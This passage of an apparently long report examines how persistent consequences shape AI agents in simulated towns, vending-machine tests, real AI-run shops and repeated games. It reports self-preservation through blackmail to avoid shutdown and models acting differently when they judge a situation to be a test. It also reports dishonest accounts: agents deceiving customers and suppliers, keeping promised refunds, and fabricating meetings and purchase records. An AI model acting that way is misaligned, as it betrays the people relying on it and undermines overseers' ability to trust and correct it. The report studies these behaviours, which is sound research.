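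Users of Genie 4 can also edit a world from inside it by describing the change they want. This feature opened to subscribers in November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). It is useful for planning a film or a game, but it brings back the freedom of make-believe, in which a pirate ship becomes a spaceship because somebody says so. An agent that can change its surroundings at will does not have to accept the consequences of its actions.

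Agents already train in such worlds. In November 2025 Google DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, an agent built on Gemini that plays three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. The first SIMA completed 31% of its more complex tasks, compared with 71% for people, and SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's performance. It could also follow instructions in worlds that Genie 3 had just generated. To improve further, it practised on tasks that Gemini set and scored, and the developers trained the next version on the record of its attempts. Its play therefore had lasting effects on the agent's parameters, as with AlphaZero, but not on the worlds it played in. An agent can learn to find a door or climb a hill in a world that lasts a few minutes, but it can't learn there that spending too much in March will cause problems in April.

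What an agent learns in a simulation may also not apply outside it. In *Virtually Impossible*, Kugele, Neemeh, Stan Franklin and colleagues compare an old pocket watch with a program that shows the same moving hands. The real watch stops after a few days if nobody winds it, wears out, and can be damaged by water. The program reproduces these effects only if a programmer included them. In a survey they cite, many of 82 roboticists reported a significant gap between simulators and reality. On these grounds, they argue against drawing conclusions about humans from virtual humans. They do not deny that software in a virtual world can be an agent, and they apply Franklin and Graesser's definition to it.

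### Fifteen days in a simulated town

In a much longer experiment in March and April 2026, the company Emergence AI left agents to run their own simulated towns for 15 days. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns with ten agents each. Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in every town.

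Each town had more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall. The agents had over 120 tools, which let them do anything from writing a blog to setting fire to a building, and they kept a log of events, a diary and notes on their relationships. An agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent began with three credits and could get more by presenting work that the others voted to reward, by asking for gifts or by stealing. The agents could pass laws with 70% of the vote and could also vote to remove a resident. The towns met the four requirements better than a board game or a Genie world, but they were not closed, since agents had access to live news, New York's weather and the internet.

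Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post about the study, gives the crime counts in the table. The deceptions are those that Akkil and colleagues confirmed against the towns' records:

| Model | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 | 4 |
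| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | 0 |

The paper's own count of punches, thefts and fires in the mixed town is 237. The deceptions in the peaceful Claude town were agents begging for credits while falsely claiming to have none. The count of deceptions leaves out 11 other false statements that were part of experiments the agents had announced.

The agents in the GPT-5-mini town read at every turn that they would die without energy, but they still failed to do what was needed to survive. The Claude and Gemini agents faced the same threat and all lived. Lasting and even fatal consequences are therefore not enough to make a system act to avoid mistakes. Nobody updated the models' parameters during the run, so the agents could adapt only through their context and stored memories.

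In one episode, a lasting effect changed an agent's behaviour. Kade, an agent that ran on Claude, committed no crimes in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day Kade threatened Flora, listed the fires and stole from Flora twice. Emergence AI presents this as evidence that safe agents can pick up bad norms from others. But the claim rests on three acts by one agent among more than 4,000, and they look more like retaliation than a change of norms. Kade was also instructed to take risks that others avoid.

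Akkil and colleagues report the opposite change for Grok, whose agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. They suggest that calmer neighbours restrained the Grok agents. The comparison is confounded because Grok ran all ten roles in the first town and only three in the second. Those three did not include the "conflict mediator", which was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict" and to use physical confrontation.

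The instructions limit the other results as well. They called violence criminal, but they also listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, which the agents had to maintain. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town from the published prompts and logs. They found that influence had no effect in the original town and that nobody enforced the rules. An agent could report a crime at the police station, but nothing followed. The deaths appear to have come from lack of energy, and some agents died with unspent credits that could have saved them. In some runs of the rebuilt town, the rules were enforced, but sanctions did not change the later behaviour of the sanctioned agents.

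Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say that the broad pattern was stable, but they publish figures from only one run of each and make no statistical claims about the models. They also used cheaper models rather than the companies' best ones. For this report's question, the study's main limit is that every town kept its state, so there was no matching town that reset each night to show what persistence contributed. The study does show that some language-model agents can keep themselves supplied for two weeks in a world where changes persist, which is evidence that this kind of sustained activity does not need a physical body.

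Emergence AI also reports that one agent, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The diary is weak evidence that Mira had a reason of its own, because a model trained on human writing may be imitating the many noble farewells in that writing.

### Real and simulated stakes

The agents in the towns knew that they were AI agents in an artificial world, and Mira tested whether its public posts could influence the people running that world. The agents may have treated a punch as a move in a game. We can learn about agents with real responsibilities from their behaviour only if models act the same way when they believe that the stakes are real.

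Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether records came from tests or ordinary use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect classification scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

A model can behave very differently when it judges a situation to be real than when it judges it to be a test. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, they told the model to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a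 test. The scenario was the same in both cases, so the difference came from within the model. This does not prove that the belief caused the choice, since reasoning that led towards blackmail might also have made the situation seem real.

A firmer test is to change what the model is told and see whether it acts differently. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found, by replaying an incident in which a model had attacked a real software project, that telling the model its target was a real person did not reduce the attacks. The two results are compatible because a model may not believe what it reads, or its belief may not affect its actions. Together they suggest that describing a situation as real in a prompt is a poor substitute for a world whose consequences the agent has learned to expect.

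An agent can also have a good reason to act differently in a test without thinking that virtual events are unreal. Tests usually end with a reset, and an agent that expects one has less reason to protect its future, as in the simple shop whose owner refills the shelves. An agent that thinks its town is an experiment may expect somebody to wipe the town afterward. It would then be reckless because it expects the consequences to be short-lived, and it might act quite differently in a virtual world that it expected to continue.

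## Consequences in markets and businesses

A business normally carries the effects of its decisions from one day to the next in its bank balance, which changes with every purchase and sale. The balance limits what the business can choose later, and if it runs out, the business can go bankrupt even though it has no body of its own.

Like most people's savings, the balance is only a number in a computer, but both can buy things because other people accept payment from them. The balance stops being a real limit if somebody tops it up whenever it runs low. It also doesn't reflect some consequences. For example, a shop that cheats a customer keeps the money, and loses money over it only if the customer stays away, warns others or sues.

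Many tests of AI agents end once the agent completes one task or transaction. *AutoVend* (2026), a test in which agents run vending businesses, contrasts these with tests in which the agent is a seller and its decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards. Researchers have now built seller tests around online shops, a supermarket and vending machines.

### A simulated vending machine

An early example came from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It searches the web for suppliers and orders from them by email. The suppliers are real companies, but a language model writes their replies. A second agent stands in for the person or robot who would fill the machine and collect the cash. Sales depend on prices,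 the weather and the day of the week.

A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. An agent that buys nothing can pay the fee for 500/2 = 250 days. Every order shortens that time unless the goods sell.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with cash and stock worth $2,218 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Most failures began with a small mistake about time. The agent tried to fill the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in an email, but the goods arrived later that day. Checking again would have been enough, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still being charged, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku demanded that a supplier pay compensation within one second, although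 the supplier had already delivered. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money.

A balance can therefore limit what an agent can do without guiding what it tries to do. The Gemini agent reacted to a loss that had not happened. Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that the models failed because their memory had filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and agents with more memory did worse.

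Backlund and Petersson also varied the daily fee, using a weaker model, GPT-4o mini. At $5 a day, every run ended within 100 days, which is how long $500 lasts at that rate. With no fee, the agent could wait indefinitely, but it sold no more than it did at $2. It tended to get stuck in a loop of waiting for the next day, and they suggest that it lacked the pressure of a regular cost. This is some evidence that consequences can prompt an agent to act, though it comes from five runs per setting with widely varying results. Stock and cash carried over from day to day whatever the fee, so the comparison shows the effect of making inaction costly, not the effect of persistence.

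A second version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended the year with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. That summer, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a version where several agents compete on the same street, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the ordinary version.

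The more profitable agents were not more honest. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money because "every dollar matters". Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote. The score is the account balance at the end of the year, so angering a customer lowers it only if the agent loses money as a result before then. These agents had become better at managing the consequences that affect the balance.

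### Claude's shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, kept notes and talked to customers on the company's messaging system. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as its wholesaler. Claudius was told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

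The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Staff also talked it into discounts and free goods. When one of them pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, even though the shop had not recovered the money it had lost.

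At the end of March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons, and promised to wear a blue blazer and red tie when delivering goods. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Claudius then noticed that the date was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, at which security staff explained that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. After giving employees this explanation, Claudius returned to normal.

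Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered. If the note helped, a record of an imaginary event had the same kind of effect as a record of a real one would have. False notes can also do practical harm. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an Andon Labs agent buying supplies for a conference. The agent noted that it had bought items when it had not, and had to order everything the night before.

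Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a more successful shop. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for each item, and new instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. The business opened branches in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

Anthropic also added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. The two sometimes talked all night about "eternal transcendence". An agent that sold custom clothing and gifts was more useful, perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

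The required checks were among the most effective changes. Anthropic compares such procedures to a firm's institutional memory, but people wrote them. Claudius's early losses led to better decisions later mainly because the staff studied the losses and changed Claudius's instructions and tools, so the learning took place in the larger system that includes the staff.

The improved agents were still easy to mislead. They were ready to agree on a future price for onions until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system. It started with $1,000, bought a games console, wine and a live fish, and ran out of money, according to Futurism.

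### Larger shops and a marketplace

By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in offices, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026 it opened a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, managed by an agent called Luna. SFist (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and let Luna spend up to $100,000 on the company credit card. Luna got the shop ready but failed to schedule staff for the opening day. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a newspaper's report that the shop was losing money fast.

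A decision can persist on paper without guiding the agent that made it. Luna, an AI store manager in San Francisco, had written a policy on lateness but forgot it, and needed a reminder before acting on an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed and carried out the decision (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Another agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, although the kitchen had no stove. The baristas displayed Mona's odd purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf (Willison, 2026).

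In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent then bargained for each of them with a budget of $100. The agents traded in four separate markets, but the employees carried out only the deals made in one, and learned which one afterwards. In that market the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The goods changed hands after the bargaining ended, so the agents could not learn from the exchange during the experiment.

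Two of the markets mixed a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, with a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Across the four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. Yet people rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair. An employee with a weaker agent could therefore get a worse deal without realising it, and so have no reason to correct or replace the agent.

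### Who bore the losses

The operators did not train the model on the results of its own trading in any of these experiments, so any effect on the agent had to come through its money, its memory or the people around it.

| Experiment | Who bore the losses? | What did a loss change for the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Nobody, because the money was simulated | It had less to spend for the rest of that run |
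| Project Vend | The companies behind the shop | It had less to spend, and people later changed its tools and instructions |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs, which holds the lease and employs the staff | It had less of its budget left |
| Project Deal | The employees, through their goods and payouts | It had less to spend during that week |

Real losses hurt more people than simulated ones, but they did not necessarily constrain the agent more. In Vending-Bench, a run ended when the agent could not pay its fee for ten days. Anthropic's shop lost money and then opened branches in two more cities. A real business can constrain an agent less than a simulation does if its owner is willing to cover the losses.

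The operators also protected other people from some of the agents' mistakes. Claudius had to ask a human before making purchases, and Andon Labs guarantees the pay of Luna's staff. These precautions are sensible, but with them in place the experiments show little about how an agent would manage without human support.

### Open and closed agent economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes markets in which AI agents trade with one another and classifies them by origin and permeability. An agent economy is intentional if somebody designs it for a purpose, or emergent if it develops as many people adopt agents for their own reasons. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy outside affect each other.

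All these experiments were intentional, but they differed in permeability. Vending-Bench took in real information about products and companies but had almost no effect on the real economy, since a bankruptcy there cost no real supplier anything. Project Vend was open because customers paid real money for real drinks, though human approval of purchases limited the damage. It fits the scheme only loosely, because most of its customers were people. Project Deal had one open market and three closed ones. Andon Market had a landlord, employees and passers-by, so it was close to ordinary participation in the human economy.

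Tomašev and colleagues expect the future agent economy to develop without deliberate design and to be closely connected to the human economy unless people act to prevent it. They cite as a warning the 2010 stock market "flash crash", which many researchers attribute to automated trading programs that reacted to one another faster than people could intervene. A separate currency for agents could partly insulate the human economy. But an agent economy with no connection to the human one would be useless to people, and no single company or government can decide how connected the whole system will be.

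Permeability measures whether consequences reach people, but not whether they persist for the agents. An agent in a closed economy could lose everything and bear the loss for years, while an agent in an open one could ruin a supplier and start again the next morning with a new account. A more permeable economy is therefore more dangerous to outsiders, but permeability alone does not give its agents a stronger reason to be careful.

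### Letting AI agents own capital

In the summer of 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies and bear responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody could hold such an agent accountable, because it has no money to lose and no body to lock up. Milei answered that bankruptcy or the loss of its assets could deter an agent that values its survival or resources. The essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, by soniafpearson, recounts the exchange and examines whether requiring money holdings would improve the behavior of "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can usefully trace to a responsible person or company.

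The part of the objection about money depends on present law, under which AI agents cannot own assets. If Milei's proposal changed that law, this part would hold only if an agent did not care about losing the money or could escape the loss. According to soniafpearson, money can deter an agent only if the agent has a persistent identity, values money, and has assets that a court can seize.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues, controversially, that US law already lets someone set up a limited liability company, put software in charge and then have every human member withdraw. But the company that pays a fine may not be the system that made the decision, as with Arbel and colleagues' algorithmic corporation. Soniafpearson calls this gap the "incidence problem". An agent might abandon a fined company, or spread its business over ten companies so that a fine on one costs it little.

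The economist Steven Shavell showed that the amount somebody can lose also matters, because liability deters them only up to that amount. Suppose an agent owns $500 and can save $100 by taking a shortcut that has a 10% chance of causing $10,000 of damage. The expected damage is 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,000, but the agent can lose only its $500, so its expected loss is $50. If it cares only about money, it takes the shortcut. The threat would outweigh the saving only if the agent had more than $1,000 to lose. A law could require that much capital, or require insurance, as the law does for drivers. An insurer would have to judge the risk from the agent's past, which is difficult if the agent can discard its old identity.

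Whether an agent values money depends on its goals. Like Arbel and colleagues, soniafpearson expects nearly every agent to need money for computing power. This is plausible for agents that must pay for it themselves, but few currently do. A capable agent might edit its own instructions to ignore fines, much as a government may refuse on principle to pay ransoms. A fine may also teach an agent that harm is acceptable at a certain price.

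Capital could be useful even if it deterred nobody, because it could compensate victims. Under maritime law, a court can seize and sell a ship to pay for damage when its owner is bankrupt or unknown. An AI's capital would similarly give victims something to claim, which answers part of Harari's worry. But it does not make the AI accountable in Hu and Rong's sense, because paying compensation need not change whatever made the decision.

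### Whose money is it?

Andon Market's website calls it an "AI-owned boutique" and quotes "Luna, Owner". *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's voice, describes the agent making most daily decisions but turning to "the Board" for problems it cannot solve. Luna controls the money as a hired manager does, because Andon Labs supplied it and would have to pay the rent if the money ran out.

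If a prompt says that an agent has $500 but its software accepts an order for $5,000, the balance is only a number in its instructions. The balances in these experiments did limit the agents, because money spent on one thing was no longer available for another. Still, they mattered to the agents mainly because the instructions asked for a profit. If Anthropic had asked Claudius to give away as much as possible, selling tungsten cubes at a loss would have been a success, because only the instructions made a loss count as failure.

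An agent can act without a stake of its own. An unpaid trustee who invests a charity's money makes real decisions and has to work within a budget that earlier decisions have reduced, even though the trustee's own savings do not change. Ownership therefore matters more to whether the agent can be penalized than to whether it is an agent.

An experimenter could give the agent more of a stake in its balance by making it pay for its own computing. In Vending-Bench, the $2 fee pays for the vending machine, not the model. If the balance instead paid for the model's computing time, and nobody topped it up, bankruptcy would stop the agent regardless of its instructions. Even then the agent might not be prudent, since some agents in Emergence AI's towns died with unspent credits.

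## Environments made up of other agents

A shop that sells a customer sour milk can refund the price and replace the carton. Its stock and bank balance may soon recover, but the consequence of the bad sale lasts in the customer's memory, and the customer may buy milk elsewhere next week.

The customer is part of the shop's environment, so the customer's memory is part of that environment's state. A debt in a ledger stays the same until someone changes the figure, but a customer may forgive the shop, forget about the milk or warn the neighbours. Customers also adjust to how the shop treats them, so a trick that worked once may stop working. An operator can restore the shop's files from a backup but cannot restore its customers, unless they too are programs that the operator runs.

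### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect, which means taking advantage of the other. A common version gives a player these points:

| Player's choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

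In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting. A defector gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. If both players reason this way, they get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose the same two players meet repeatedly. Every round offers the same choices for the same points, so nothing that matters carries over except what the players remember. One of them cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever, a strategy known as grim trigger. Against this player, cooperating in every round is worth

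3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)

Defecting earns 5 now but at most 1 in each later round, which is worth

5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Cooperation is at least as good if 3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, and so

γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

| γ | Cooperate for ever | Defect and face retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.33 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
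| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

As before, γ can also stand for the chance of another round. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) calculates such thresholds for several games and sets the chance of another round above them in its experiments with language models.

Temporary retaliation can also deter defection. Compared with continued cooperation, a defector gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in each round of retaliation. If the partner retaliates for n rounds and then cooperates again, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when γ + γ² + … + γⁿ ≥ 1. One round of retaliation is not enough for any γ below 1. Two rounds are enough if γ is at least about 0.62, and five if it is at least about 0.51. Five rounds of retaliation therefore deter defection almost as well as permanent retaliation.

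Cooperation can be the better choice when γ meets the threshold, but it isn't guaranteed. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, defecting is the better choice at any γ. The argument for cooperation also fails if the players know which round is the last. In a game of exactly ten rounds, nobody can punish a defection in round 10, so both players should defect in that round. Cooperating in round 9 can't change this, so they should defect in round 9 too, and so on back to the first round.

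### Reputation and new names

All this assumes that players can recognise whoever betrayed them. If a player can instead defect and return under a new name, and the others trust strangers, it earns 5 in every round instead of 3, so defecting is the better choice however much it values the future. Taking a new name resets the agent's situation, as the owner does by refilling the shop, except that the agent can do it by itself.

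Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much a community loses when its members can change names freely. In their model, a large population pairs off at random in each period to play a prisoner's dilemma. A fraction α of the players then leaves, and newcomers take their place. Everyone can look up what each name has done. Players with permanent names can sustain cooperation by defecting against anyone who broke the rules in the previous period, but if names are free, a rule-breaker can return under a new one.

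Cooperation can survive free names if newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them, and a name with a good record then becomes worth keeping. If a tenth of the players leave in each period, established players need to do this in about 58% of such meetings. The dues fall on honest newcomers too. Full cooperation would earn each player an average of 1 point per period in this version of the game, and the dues reduce that to

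1 − α/(2 − α)

or about 0.95 when α = 0.1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. Players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether if anybody defects, but then one person who hit the wrong key would ruin things for everyone.

An entry fee for each name would also discourage cheating, but a fee high enough to deter the rich would keep out the poor. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per community, using encryption so that even the intermediary does not learn which pseudonym belongs to whom. This works only if the intermediary can tell applicants apart. Because operators can copy and reset AI agents, an agent's pseudonym would have to be tied to something harder to duplicate, such as a deposit or a responsible owner.

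### Language models in repeated games

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which language models played the iterated prisoner's dilemma against each other and against fixed strategies such as grim trigger. The prompt included the points, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after each round. A model that takes future rounds into account should cooperate much less when another round is unlikely.

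| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour fits the threshold of 0.5 well, but GPT-4o-mini's does not fit it at all. The rise to 96% may simply be because, when matches last 1.3 rounds on average, about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, when there is nothing yet to retaliate against. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, and the models also faced different opponents in each condition because successful strategies multiplied between phases of a tournament.

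Other studies give mixed evidence on how common Gemini's pattern is. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) used a game in which agents could help one another and pass on gossip about who had helped. Most models cooperated more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99, especially those trained to reason at length. *CoopEval* (2026), a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation, found that the chance of another round did not affect cooperation when the same agents met repeatedly. When agents could see one another's reputations, they cooperated more if another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. How agents respond to the prospect of future rounds therefore seems to depend on the model and the set-up.

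It also depends on what the experimenters tell the models. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) re-examined a repeated game in which models cooperated 89–95% of the time. Nobody had told the models that the game had a maximum length, so they could reasonably have expected it to continue. An earlier version of the work had described the limit as known, which would have made this cooperation irrational.

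Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told models when the game would end. The study tested 25 models on 38 games, and most of the games about cooperation lasted ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% in the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 100% to 57%, while GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3% throughout. People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round of such games.

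Gemini 3 Pro's sudden change is strong evidence that it took the end of the game into account. Opus's decline is harder to interpret because it played against fixed strategies, including one that always defects, and cooperated only 4.5% of the time after an opponent had defected. Some of its lower cooperation in round 10 is therefore probably retaliation. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may instead not have reasoned backwards from the end. GPT-5 Nano's constant defection is also ambiguous. The backward argument leads to constant defection in a game of known length, but a program that could only defect would produce the same record.

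The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most discussed games, so a model could have learned how to play it from text. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorization was of little use in their tournaments, because the length of a match was uncertain and the literature contained no advice on playing against other language models. Their argument rules out a memorized sequence of moves but not a general rule, since textbooks also explain that players should defect when the game is about to end. Still, a model that adjusts its moves to the chance of another round is responding to the future, even if it learned the rule from text. GPT-4o-mini's steady cooperation looks more like a habit, because it continued even when further rounds were too unlikely to justify it.

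The models' explanations are weaker evidence than their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 explanations and found that models often discussed how long the match might last. But in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) found that agents told to be deceptive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and that the words in their private reasoning did not indicate which promises they meant to keep.

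The same experiment illustrates that other agents can make a mistake last much longer than it otherwise would, but that an agent can also apologise to them. Two copies of a small model, Gemma-3-12B, played for 30 rounds without knowing how long the game would last. The software reversed one move in ten at random, so neither player could be sure that a defection was deliberate. In one game without messages, a player defected in round 6 to test its partner. Each then punished the other at the wrong moments, and by round 20 both had given up cooperating for the rest of the game. In a game with messages, both players defected in rounds 16 and 17, but one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate again, and they did. Across all games between agents without special instructions, messages raised the chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 9% to 22%.

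### A shared lake

An agent that shares a natural resource has to work out the later effects of its choices for itself, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the prompt states what each combination of choices is worth. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulation called GovSim. In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake for 12 months. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent catches 10 tons, the 50 that remain grow back to 100. If each catches 12, the lake holds 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, too little for a third catch of the same size. After each catch, the agents learned how much everyone had taken and could discuss it.

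GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models, kept the resource going for the full year in 53.3% of its runs. Most models never kept it going that long, and several exhausted it in the first month. Groups that could not talk overused the resource by 22% more than groups that could. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to an inability to foresee the long-term effects of greed. Survival lengthened by four months on average when they added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues relate this sentence to the moral question "What if everybody did that?", but it may have helped mainly because it gave agents the safe amount, so they didn't have to calculate it.

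In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents shared the resource for three months before a selfish newcomer joined them. Survival fell to 33.3%. In one of the more successful runs, the newcomer took a large catch, the others objected, and it took less from then on. The newcomer had to deal with the result of earlier bargaining that it had not experienced.

These were models of 2023 and 2024, and later studies have found more models that do well. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, confirmed the main results and found that another large model, DeepSeek-V3, also did well. In mixed groups, stronger models could lead weaker ones to fish more sustainably. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, built a related game for four agents. When all had equal power, five of the six models in the main comparison preserved the resource in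 every run. The temptation to take more was weaker than in GovSim, though, because each agent also earned a share of whatever the group left untouched. Taking one more unit gained an agent 1 point but reduced its own share by 0.75 of a point.

Borah then let one agent, the "king", choose last and take as much as it liked. GPT-4o still preserved the resource in every run, but GPT-5, which had preserved it when the agents were equals, now failed to in every run. Borah details two of the runs in which the resource survived, one with GPT-4o and one with o3. In both, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share. This is what one would expect from an agent that spares the resource for later rounds, though one cannot tell from two selected runs how common it is.

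The agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) could also create lasting consequences on purpose. They wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them, and the software enforced every approved law by running it in each later round. Laws could limit catches, share out savings or expel a member. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round and dropped out permanently if it fell short. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

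When the lake could feed everyone, the community lasted and nobody starved in 52.5% of runs without lawmaking and 75% of runs with it, though the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When the lake could not feed everyone, the shares were 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. The agents often drafted laws that would have saved the rest of the group by expelling someone, but voted them down. In a separate test, a law that would expel a named agent at once won 8% of votes, while a version that delayed the expulsion until a later crisis won 55%. Voters who saw the program's code could mostly describe the expulsion, so they had not simply overlooked it. The agents took future consequences into account, but the weight they gave them depended heavily on how the ballot presented those consequences.

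### The AI Village

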